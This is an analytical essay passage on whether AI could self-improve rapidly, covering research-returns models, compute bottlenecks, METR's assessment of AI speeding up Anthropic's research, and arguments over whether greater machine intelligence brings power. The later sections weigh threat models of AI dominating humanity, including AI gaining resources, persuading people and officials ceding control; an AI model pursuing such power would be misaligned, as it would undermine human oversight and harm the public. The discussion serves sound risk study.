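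The pace of software progress is uncertain too. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that the computing needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) instead finds a 16-fold to 60-fold improvement a year for models released from 2023 to 2025. Putting those figures into Ho and Whitfill's second method would raise r from 0.96 to between 2.4 and 3.6. MIRI's figures include later stages of training and measure the computing needed to match capabilities that other models already had, so they may overstate progress at the frontier. Still, any single estimate of r is hard to trust when it depends so heavily on a disputed input.

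### The bottleneck rule

So far the model has assumed that research needs nothing but researchers. In practice it also needs experiments, and a step that AI does not speed up can limit the whole process. If AI makes a share s of the work instantaneous and the rest is unchanged, the whole speeds up by at most

1 / (1 − s)

If a project takes 90 days of thinking and programming and 10 days of waiting for experiments, making the thinking and programming instantaneous would still leave 10 days, so the project would be only ten times as fast. Thorstad uses the same nine-tenths example, which he credits to the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, to argue that a single bottleneck is enough to slow an intelligence explosion.

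By this rule, the last tasks to be automated matter most. Automating 90% of the work instead of 50% raises the limit on the speedup from twofold to tenfold, and automating 99% raises it to a hundredfold. Research by Davidson and colleagues, which Chan and colleagues cite, finds that an explosion is possible despite such bottlenecks if both software and hardware research are automated fast enough. Nobody has good data on which tasks will take longest to automate.

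The rule also holds only if the rest of the work is unchanged. Suppose that waiting for experiments takes up 40% of the time spent on AI research (an invented figure). Instantaneous thinking would then make research at most 2.5 times as fast. But if the AI also chose experiments so well that it needed only half as many, the limit would double to five times the current speed.

### The dispute over computing power for experiments

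Testing a new training method usually requires chips to train models. In a software-only explosion, the number of chips stays roughly fixed while the number of AI systems doing research grows rapidly. So the dispute is about how well extra thinking can substitute for extra experiments.

Economists describe this with a number called ρ. Suppose that thinking and computing power start out equally important, and that the supply of thinking then becomes unlimited while the chips stay the same. The standard formula gives these limits:

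| ρ | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2-fold |
| −0.5 | 4-fold |
| −0.2 | 32-fold |
| 0 | no limit |

The first row applies the bottleneck rule with s = 50%. Davidson considers the third row in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, where he puts the limit at about 30-fold. He is responding to an Epoch AI blog post, which argues that a software-driven acceleration would last only until computing power became the bottleneck, but admits that there is no good estimate of how soon that would be.

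Some historical evidence suggests that ρ is not far below zero. The ratio of computing power to researchers has changed by orders of magnitude, and if ρ were strongly negative, either computing power or researchers should have become a hard limit by now. This argument is weaker if researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, because those models have grown along with the supply of chips.

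Even with no upper limit, limited computing power could prevent an explosion. Ho and Whitfill work through the case where ρ is 0 and computing counts for two thirds of research input. Doubling the number of AI researchers then raises total research input by only 26%, and r falls to a third of its previous value. Their estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 become about 0.4 to 0.6, and the most optimistic figure based on MIRI's range falls to about 1.2.

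Eth and Davidson accept that fixed hardware lowers r, and they reduce their own best guess from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2. But they see several ways round the problem:

- More efficient software makes each experiment cheaper, so the same chips can run more of them.
- Small experiments can predict large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.
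- AI researchers could catch errors before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear.
- Research could move towards methods that need little computing, such as better prompts and tools.

More efficient software may do little to reduce the computing that useful experiments need. If software becomes ten times as efficient, developers can repeat earlier experiments with a tenth of the computing, but they can also train models that would previously have needed ten times as much computing. If a useful experiment has to be a fixed fraction of the size of those larger models, it needs as much computing as before. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data used in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Whitfill and Wu, a software-only explosion is not possible if experiments have to grow in this way.

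It is unclear whether small experiments can replace large ones. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains at large scale but fairly small ones at small scale, so a company that ran only small tests could have missed much of its value. But researchers have repeatedly extrapolated successfully from very small models, and AI may get better at this. The need for experiments is still the best reason to doubt a software-only explosion, because a plausible allowance for it pushes most estimates of r below 1. In reality, the supply of chips would keep growing, which makes acceleration more likely than these calculations suggest, though it would build up more slowly than software alone would allow.

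### Thorstad's wider case

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may reach human intelligence, but he objects to the claim that its intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate through many orders of magnitude. He says this claim is extraordinary and so needs extraordinary evidence.

One of his main reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced over 40 new drugs approved in the United States, but in the 2000s it produced less than one. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but only because the industry increased its research effort enough to offset an 18-fold fall in research productivity.

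The growth model already allows for this through β, and the chip example counts against Thorstad's argument. Over those 43 years, the number of transistors doubled more than 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, which implies an r of about 5. If better chips had supplied proportionately more chip researchers, progress would have accelerated despite the falling productivity. This estimate of r is too high for a fair comparison with AI software, because the research effort included equipment as well as people, but it shows that r can be well above 1 even when difficulty rises steeply.

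Thorstad also argues that performance grows much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power have brought at best linear gains. Transistor counts rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. This is a good argument against equating intelligence with computing power. But Ord's point about scales applies here too, since linear progress in chess ratings is exponential progress in the odds of winning. The growth model also requires only that the amount of research a fixed stock of chips can do increases, not that intelligence rises in proportion to computing power.

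His appeal to physical limits is sound, but it doesn't establish how far away those limits are. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate very roughly that language models need 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain uses by adulthood. Closing that gap alone would take about 17 doublings of efficiency. François Chollet, another critic, also argues that constraints and diminishing returns would prevent AI from rapidly advancing beyond human control, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

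Thorstad successfully challenges both Good's use of "unquestionably" and the evidence Chalmers offered. His case that acceleration is improbable is weaker, because his examples show that further progress gets harder, but not that the difficulty would grow faster than an AI workforce.

### Why a limited explosion would still matter

AI could be transformative with much less than the explosion Thorstad attacks. Even if r is below 1, replacing thousands of human researchers with millions of AI ones could bring a burst of progress before it slows. Eth and Davidson give an example with r = 0.7 and λ = 1, in which the first doubling of efficiency takes one month and each later doubling takes 35% longer than the last. Efficiency would still improve about 30-fold in a little under a year. They compare this, very roughly, with the progress the best models now make each year from software, chips and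 spending combined, but the 30-fold gain would start from AI that could already do all AI research.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think there is a roughly even chance that AI research would feed on itself and accelerate. Estimates of r vary too widely for anyone to be much more definite. But their main conclusion doesn't depend on this feedback loop. They calculate that a century of technological progress would fit into a decade if total research effort grew about 600-fold over that decade. In their conservative scenario, there is no software feedback loop and training runs have stopped growing, but the efficiency of AI and the stock of chips that run it keep increasing. AI research effort then grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade.

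MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for physical experiments and equipment, which still leaves a thousand-fold margin. But if experiments that AI cannot speed up make up a fifth of the work, the bottleneck rule limits the speed-up to fivefold, however much the thinking grows. They reply that AI would design far better experiments, and that overall progress depends on the average field rather than the slowest. Mathematics and computer science could advance quickly while drug development lagged. That is plausible, but a century's worth of progress concentrated in mathematics and computer science would not bring a century's worth of new medicines.

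A smaller speed-up could still be hard to manage, because people and institutions would not speed up with the technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days at ten times the historical pace.

### What the argument establishes without data

Reasoning alone can show that accelerating self-improvement is possible and what conditions it would require. AI would have to do nearly all of the research, and each doubling of research effort would have to more than double software efficiency without a matching increase in chips. The acceleration would then continue until the rounds of improvement could not get any shorter or the software approached its limits. Reasoning alone cannot show whether these conditions hold, so the argument by itself is not a good reason to put the chance of accelerating self-improvement near 0% or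 near 100%.

Better data could narrow that range. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover, which would directly test how far thinking can replace experiments. Chan and colleagues want AI companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers. Measurements of how much AI already speeds up research inside the companies also help, but they come from a period when people still did part of the work and the supply of chips was growing.

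Even strong evidence that r is above 1 would mainly support the premise that capabilities will keep rising. The obstacles outside the laboratory that Narayanan points to would remain.

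## Evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research

The most detailed measurements of how much AI already speeds up AI research come from inside Anthropic. METR staff worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their assessment on 5 November. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI had caused most of the acceleration. They limited the first conclusion to well-specified tasks.

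### METR's access and Anthropic's redactions

METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute and headcount figures, records of how algorithms had become more efficient, and counts of the code staff had written. Its researchers also interviewed about 15 key employees, according to extracts in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic refused a small number of requests for data, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

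In return, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions freely and say whether they depended on the redacted material. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's text, adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Publishing all of the evidence might therefore not have settled the matter.

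Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. In the statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That reason is believable, but the redactions mean the public has to rely on METR's judgement without seeing most of the evidence.

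### Faster growth since October 2025

The main evidence left in the public version is Anthropic's scores on AECI, its own capability index. METR found that these scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, Chan and Huamani quote METR as saying that Anthropic appears to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it.

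The index's arbitrary scale doesn't affect this ratio, but the comparison assumes that a one-point gain near the top represents as much progress as one lower down.

Anthropic had reported a figure of 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes models Anthropic had not released. The assessment lists three recent ones, whose training runs finished between July and October. They matter more than the small change in the figure suggests, because they rule out the possibility that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the old pace. As thezvi points out, the public models alone could be used to argue for that view.

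The philosopher Toby Ord thinks progress has sped up by less. He argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain, and that without this gain progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. To use invented numbers, suppose the index used to rise 10 points a year and then rose 19 in the year after October 2025. If 5 of those points came from the larger run, the remaining 14 would be 1.4 times the earlier yearly rise.

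METR repeated its analysis with different statistical methods, different benchmarks and some models left out, and almost every version still gave a ratio of about two. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez calls Ord's objection the strongest she has seen. She also relays safety researcher Buck Shlegeris's reply that the index was not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic left visible. METR's overall estimate is about twofold, but it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3, a range that includes Ord's figure.

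METR had good reason to expect a smaller speedup, because much of AI's progress comes from using more computing power, which faster research alone can't accelerate. If half of past progress came from computing power and half from research, research would have to contribute three times as much to double the overall pace. The staff who worked on the assessment changed their minds after seeing the internal data, though they still disagreed with one another.

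Outsiders changed their minds too. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. He now thinks superintelligence within one or two years is much more likely than he did before. But he and others who revised their forecasts relied on the same assessment, so their agreement isn't independent evidence.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

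METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic trains its models with more computing power every year, but it also did so before October 2025. That steady growth helps to explain the old trend, but computing power could explain the steeper trend only if it had started growing faster.

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. Progress is about 1.9 times as fast as before, so AI would contribute about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. Without AI's help, Anthropic would still be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues' figure of 1.7 for AI's effect, which led them to change their forecasts in November, is consistent with this split.

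Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80%. Three kinds of evidence remain:

- The acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours.
- Anthropic's researchers describe large gains. One told METR that the company had found promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks".
- By Anthropic's own figures, Claude did almost none of the company's research work from start to finish early in 2026, and about a quarter of it by August, with people supervising.

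The timing of the acceleration is the weakest of this evidence. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Progress has also sped up before without AI doing the research. Epoch AI attributed the acceleration it found in several capability measures to reasoning models, which people developed. The rising share of work that Claude completes is better evidence, because it could explain why the faster pace has lasted.

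METR also looked for limits in algorithms, data, training compute and the computing power available for experiments, and tentatively found that none of them would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. This bears on the dispute about experiments, because METR should have seen some sign if Anthropic had already been running out of computing power for them. But a shortage could slow acceleration well before it stopped progress. METR also looked at a company where AI did only part of the work, and a much larger AI workforce would create far more demand for the same chips.

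### Other explanations for the faster progress

Anthropic could have sped up by spending more. Excluding training compute does not rule this out, because money also buys researchers, data and chips for experiments. Todd calculates that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, so it has had much more to spend. But inputs that grow at a constant rate tend to produce progress at a constant rate, so an input other than AI could explain the change in October 2025 only if it started growing faster around then and kept doing so. METR thinks a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. Outsiders can't verify this because Anthropic withheld much of the evidence on these inputs.

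Anthropic may also have been catching up. Its speed-up looks smaller when METR compares Anthropic's models with other companies' models instead of with Anthropic's earlier ones. A company that is behind can adopt methods its rivals have already proved, so it may improve faster for a while even if the field as a whole can't move any faster than before. If this explains the speed-up, Anthropic should slow down once it has caught up.

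Another possible reason for the smaller figure, according to METR, is that Anthropic had tuned its models less closely to the tests than its rivals had. In that case, the comparison understates how much Anthropic improved. But if Anthropic had recently begun to train more heavily on the kinds of task in the index, its scores would have risen faster than its models' general abilities. According to Rodriguez, the economist Karthik Tadepalli examined public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but was convinced by it.

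The ratio also depends on the earlier period, and METR warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a normal rate would have been 20% higher, the acceleration would be about 1.6 times instead of 1.9.

AECI's focus on verifiable tasks is a more serious limitation. OpenAI's records of its own research show much slower growth than benchmarks at 80% success, and Naam notes that Anthropic has not released comparable data. But the index can also understate progress. METR says that growth in AI's scores on mathematics benchmarks has not sped up much, even as AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. A doubling on AECI therefore doesn't mean that progress at messy work has doubled, and the true change could be smaller or larger.

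### The August risk report and Anthropic's threshold

METR also reviewed the risk report that Anthropic published in August, in which the company put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. The public wording was true, but a reader could reasonably have taken it to mean 1.3 or 1.5. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

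The factor of two matters because of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic meets the threshold if a model could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also meets it if the company makes, or expects to make, two years' worth of baseline progress in one year. In this second case, AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

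METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had met the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. On 9 November, Anthropic judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but called that judgement uncertain. The next day, in a filing for its planned share sale, it announced that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. The two statements are compatible because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research.

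It makes sense for a safety policy to count expected acceleration, because an acceleration shows up in benchmark scores only after the research behind it is over, and Anthropic admits that it has failed to notice one until afterwards. But the announcement adds little evidence to METR's assessment. Anthropic has not published how much acceleration it expects, from which models or when, and METR could not publish the company's forecasts for future models either. The announcement does show that Anthropic expects the pace to keep rising, because its policy makes that expectation a condition of meeting the threshold.

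### Self-reported gains and measured ones

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because a gain for one person is not an equal gain for the company. Even if the figure were right for some tasks, the company might only have doubled its output. By the bottleneck rule, speeding up 55% of the work twelvefold and leaving the rest unchanged makes the whole about twice as fast.

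In May, METR (2026) had already reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that a similar survey of staff provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

METR's distrust of self-reports comes from its own trial in early 2025, in which experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI and others without. They took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The models in that trial are long out of date. A follow-up with late-2025 models (METR, February 2026) found that the original developers took 18% less time with AI and newly recruited ones 4% less, though neither result ruled out a slowdown. METR thinks the true gains could be much larger, because the experiment tended to miss the developers and tasks that benefited most.

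A survey by METR (2026), published in May, asked people how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable it made their work. The table shows these results as multiples of what people achieved without AI.

| Measurement | Period | Speed or value of work |
|---|---|---|
| Developer trial | early 2025 | 0.84 times the speed |
| Follow-up, original developers | late 2025 | 1.2 times the speed |
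| Follow-up, new developers | late 2025 | 1.04 times the speed |
| METR's survey, median answers | March 2026 | 3 times the speed, 2 times the value |
| Anthropic's Slack polls | October 2026 | 12 times the productivity |

Part of the increase down the table must come from better models, but the last two rows are based on people's opinions. The survey also shows that speed is a poor guide to usefulness, because AI makes some tasks so quick that people do many more of them, including ones that would not have been worth doing before.

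The same problem affects counts of code. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code per day to the company's software as they did from 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR put this figure into several standard economic models. If the code is as good and as concise as before, all the models imply that coding agents more than doubled each researcher's effective output, though some of his colleagues disagree.

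Comments on Kwa's note point out that if coding took up half of a researcher's time, and each piece of research needed fixed amounts of code and other work, then the output of both could at most double, even if writing code took no time. An eightfold increase would require coding to have taken up at least seven eighths of the job. So either researchers now use code in place of other work, such as trying an idea instead of thinking it through, or much of the additional code is less valuable. One commenter described testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often.

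*My picture of the present in AI*, an outside analysis published in the spring, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, gave a lower estimate. It put the speed-up of research engineering at about 1.4 times at the start of 2026, rising to about 1.6 times at OpenAI and Anthropic. Engineering is only part of research, so overall progress would have sped up by less.

### Testing AI on research tasks

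Another approach is to give AI and people the same research problem and compare what each achieves on the same budget. METR's expenditure horizon is the budget at which a person becomes better value than an AI agent. In July 2026, METR (2026) applied it to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. METR (2026) had explained in an earlier note that such contests are useful because the task resembles real AI research, agents can compete under comparable conditions, and the long record of human entries gives a rough idea of what each improvement cost.

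METR estimated that making the training 1% faster now costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. An agent is better value only if it can find the same improvement for less, including the cost of running it and the chips for its experiments. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reported that early results were underwhelming but that the newest models could change that, and stronger models have appeared since.

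The speedrun may also understate what agents can do on newer problems. People have been improving the NanoGPT record for a long time and have probably found the easy gains, while a research question nobody has worked on may still offer plenty.

### What a doubled pace shows about the returns to research

A doubled pace is not yet an intelligence explosion, because a useful tool can raise the pace once and leave it there. Three invented futures show the difference, with the pace of progress in 2025 set at 1:

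| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's help stays constant | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| AI's help grows, but ideas get harder to find even faster | 2 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Each gain speeds up the next | 2 | 4 | 8 |

All three rows agree about 2026, the only year for which METR has data. METR saw evidence that some growth rates had recently increased further, which fits the last two rows better than the first. But it had too few new models to measure reliably whether the acceleration is itself increasing.

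The doubling also provides little evidence about r, the returns to research. It suggests that AI's contribution works like additional research effort, but r also depends on how quickly ideas are getting harder to find, which the doubling does not measure.

The speed of the change suggests that the feedback loop was not the main cause. Suppose that r is 1.2, that AI does all the research and that doubling research effort doubles the pace of progress. The pace then doubles only after software efficiency has doubled six times. If the first doubling takes six to eight months, as the usual estimates of software progress suggest, all six take roughly 27 to 37 months. Anthropic's pace doubled in about one year, while people still directed most of the work. Under MIRI's much higher estimates of software progress, the six doublings would take only about a year, but a simpler explanation for Anthropic's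 speedup is that AI took over a growing share of the tasks.

Handing research tasks to AI can raise the pace of research whether r is above or below 1. If AI went from doing half of the research almost instantly to doing three quarters of it, the bottleneck rule would allow the pace to rise from twice the old rate to four times, even with r at 0.7. So even if the pace doubles again in 2027, the burst of progress could later fade. The effect of r will be much easier to see once people have few research tasks left to hand over, because any further rise in the pace will then have to come from the feedback loop or from more chips.

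## Whether greater intelligence brings greater power

A company whose AI does more and more of its research may develop far more capable models, but those models would transform society only if their capabilities gave someone power. The best-known argument that greater capability would bring power starts with humans' position relative to other animals.

### The argument from human dominance

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nick Bostrom gave the argument its usual form. Gorillas are much stronger than people, yet whether gorillas survive now depends more on people than on gorillas. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom attributes this to abilities that human brains have and other brains lack. He infers that humanity could come to depend in the same way on machines that think better than people do. In steps:

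1. Humans dominate other species because humans are more intelligent.
2. Machines may come to exceed humans in intelligence by a wide margin.
3. So machines, or the people who command them, may come to dominate everyone else.

Only one species has ever dominated the planet in this way, so the argument generalises from a single case. Among people, the link between intelligence and power looks loose. The best mathematicians, for example, seldom lead governments or get their way in politics. Yudkowsky answers that people differ very little from one another compared with how much any person differs from a chimpanzee, so comparing people hides the effect. He adds that charm, cunning and planning come from the brain just as mathematics does. That is reasonable, but it relies partly on a broader definition of "intelligence", and much of the dispute depends on how broadly the word is defined.

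### Three meanings of intelligence

The narrowest meaning of intelligence is performance on tests. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that language models can already beat the human average on IQ tests, but they think this establishes very little. Skill at solving puzzles may go along with other abilities in people, but a correlation within one species may not hold for machines.

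Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a much wider meaning in 2007. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they give a formula for it:

intelligence of agent π = the sum, over all environments μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here V(π, μ) is the agent's expected reward in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates that environment. A 10-bit environment has a weight of about one in a thousand and a 20-bit environment about one in a million, so simple environments count most. No general method can compute K, so the formula is a definition and not a usable test.

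Chilson and Schwitzgebel also treat intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, but they add that the agent must do so by using information. They argue that no one can reduce this ability to a single number without arbitrary choices, because there are too many kinds of goal and environment and no correct way to weight them. On their view, intelligence is a collection of different skills. They call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make, sometimes within the same field.

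| Meaning | Do machines exceed people? | Would more of it bring power? |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on tests | Yes, on many tests | Only if the tested skills are useful elsewhere |
| Achieving goals across environments | Unknown, since nobody can compute the score | Almost by definition |
| A bundle of unlike skills | In some skills | It depends which skills |

The argument from human dominance can switch from one meaning of "intelligence" to another. The evidence for step 2 consists largely of test results, but step 1 needs the second meaning, because people don't dominate gorillas by doing better on written tests. In that sense, the claim that intelligence brings power is close to a tautology, since power is itself the ability to bring about what one wants. The claim therefore can't show that a model that proves theorems could also run a country or overthrow its government.

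Even under the second meaning, intelligence differs from power. Legg and Hutter's score adds up an agent's results over every possible environment, while power concerns only what the agent can do from its position in the actual world. A general who loses his army, for example, loses power without becoming less intelligent.

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project argues that the word "intelligence" is usable even though it is hard to define. It cites a 2017 parody in which Garfinkel and colleagues "prove" that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Size is just as hard to define. A snake may be longer than a person but much thinner, and it isn't obvious whether height, weight or volume should count. Yet a jumbo jet is plainly larger than a person. Similarly, Mozart and Einstein were both more intelligent than a tree shrew, even though there may be no answer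 to which of them was more intelligent.

The parody works because a jumbo jet is larger than a person on nearly every measure, so it doesn't matter how the measures are weighted. The parody would apply equally well to a machine that outperformed people at nearly every skill, which is how Bostrom defines superintelligence, but it doesn't apply to present models, which have proved famous conjectures and also fail at tasks such as remembering to pick up a child from school. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI's abilities to stay uneven for as long as its design differs from the brain's.

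The argument is a tautology unless particular skills are specified. Once they are, it becomes the empirical claim that AI will surpass people at the skills that let someone gain control in the real world, such as planning, invention, persuasion and hacking, and that those skills will be enough to gain it.

### Culture and cooperation

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich rejects step 1. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he argues that people dominate the planet because they learn from one another and build up know-how over generations. He thinks a single human brain is not very impressive without that inheritance.

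One of Henrich's examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people lived there without difficulty, partly on a fern called nardoo. Burke and Wills ate nardoo too, but they didn't know how to prepare it safely, and both died. Henrich also cites an experiment in which children of two and a half did about as well as chimpanzees on problems about space, quantities and causes, and were far ahead only in social skills, above all in learning from others.

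If Henrich is right, a lone machine cleverer than any person might fare no better than Burke and Wills, but an AI need not work alone. *Machines of Loving Grace*, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, describes a future system whose makers could run millions of copies, separately or together, each working roughly 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. A million copies at ten times human speed would do ten million years of human thinking every year.

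AI systems can also inherit knowledge more easily than people can. They are trained on much of what people have written, and when a developer trains new knowledge or skills into a model, every copy of the new version has them, whereas people have to teach each child from the start. Henrich's account therefore supports the case for transformative AI in one respect, because machines individually no cleverer than people could still form a larger and better-connected population of learners.

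There are two reasons for doubt. First, cultures improve partly because people try different things and imitate whatever works, but copies of one model tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. Second, people learned how to prepare nardoo by trying things, probably over many generations, not by reasoning alone, and each trial took as long as the physical process required. A million copies of a model can do a million times as much thinking, but they can run more trials only where they have laboratories, money or people to carry them out.

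### Resources, legitimacy and physical action

Power usually takes resources as well as skill, so how much a more intelligent side can achieve depends on what it starts with. As a rough analogy, a strong chess program can start without its queen and still beat most amateurs, but it can't beat anyone with only a king.

AI starts with no property, office or body of its own. A judge's order has force because of the judge's position, so a wiser order written by a machine would bind nobody. On a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Sayash Kapoor argued that even capable systems can't exercise power unless people and institutions choose to let them. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, argues that many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

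Yudkowsky answers the claim that intelligence is no match for a gun by pointing out that someone had to invent guns. An intelligent agent can likewise earn or make many resources, or persuade others to provide them. The system Amodei describes has no body, but it can order materials over the internet, operate laboratory equipment and give people instructions.

People may also hand over power to AI without a struggle. The AI Futures Project thinks the adopters who matter most are the AI companies, governments and armed forces, and that the boldest users set the pace of adoption. Its example is the tariffs the Trump administration announced in April 2025. The calculation behind them made little economic sense, but it matched what four popular AI models recommended when people asked them for a tariff policy. The government denied having used AI and wouldn't explain who had done the calculation.

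If the rumour was true, a model's answer affected world trade because an official with legitimacy acted on it, although the model had none itself. The official could have rejected the answer, and a later official could reverse the policy, so the model's influence fell well short of control. It would come closer to control if officials could no longer judge the advice, or if ignoring it put them at too great a disadvantage against rivals who followed the advice of their own models.

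The objection is strong against the idea that a very intelligent system would be powerful as soon as it was switched on, but weaker against the idea that it could become powerful over a period of years. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the limits on AI's power are outside the AI "and should be", but "should be" is a recommendation, which protects people only if they follow it.

### Whether tools keep people ahead

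In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor instead attribute human dominance to knowledge and technology. People today have nearly the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as one more technology that adds to human power, as earlier ones did. They conclude that the right comparison is between AI and people using AI, and they don't think AI is more intelligent than those people in any useful sense.

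Narayanan and Kapoor separate two causal steps. More capability may give AI systems more power, and more power may lead to a loss of human control. People who worry about superintelligence mostly think nobody can block the first step, so they try to make powerful systems safe. Narayanan and Kapoor want to block it by limiting what AI systems are allowed to do.

Their comparison depends on whether the person in the team contributes anything. They admit that in chess a person with a program can hardly do better than play whatever the program suggests, but they consider chess exceptional because speed matters so much in it. Where a practical job needs superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic systems for the fast parts, and people stay in charge of the whole operation.

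The size of a task, as well as its speed, can keep a person from contributing much to a team with AI. Someone checking a proof of 17 million lines, for example, adds little to it. In such cases a person with AI is no more capable than the AI alone, and stays in charge only through the right to say no. That right may be enough, but it depends on law, habit and engineering rather than on any ability that people have and machines lack.

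The comparison also treats humanity as one party. In the nineteenth century, steam-powered gunboats increased the power of the people who operated them over the people they shelled. This is why step 3 of the argument includes "the people who command them". Even if AI never acts on its own, a group with much better AI than everyone else could dominate the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about tools does not rule this out, though they recognise the danger, and much of what they recommend aims to keep power from concentrating.

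### Amodei's marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei uses the economic idea of marginal returns to ask how much being smarter would help with a particular task, and how soon. If an air force has 100 planes and 60 pilots, 40 more pilots are very useful, but another 40 are no use without more planes. Likewise, more intelligence may help with one task but add little to another that is limited by something else. Amodei names five such limiting factors and thinks that, given time, intelligence can find ways around some of them.

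| Limiting factor | Example | How intelligence might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace | Experiments in glassware that replace tests on live animals |
| Need for data | Physicists can't choose between theories without a larger particle accelerator | Building the accelerator sooner |
| Intrinsic complexity | Chaotic systems | Very little |
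| Constraints from humans | Laws on clinical trials, people's habits | Better trial procedures |
| Physical laws | The speed of light | None |

Amodei suggests using history to see where a shortage of intelligence limits progress. In biology, a few researchers make a surprising share of the great discoveries, often more than one each, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many discoveries could also have come earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but it took another 25 years for anyone to realize that it could be used to edit genes in general. Amodei concludes that a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries ten times as fast. This history is evidence for his claim about discovery, but weaker evidence about turning discoveries into treatments, which requires years of trials on patients.

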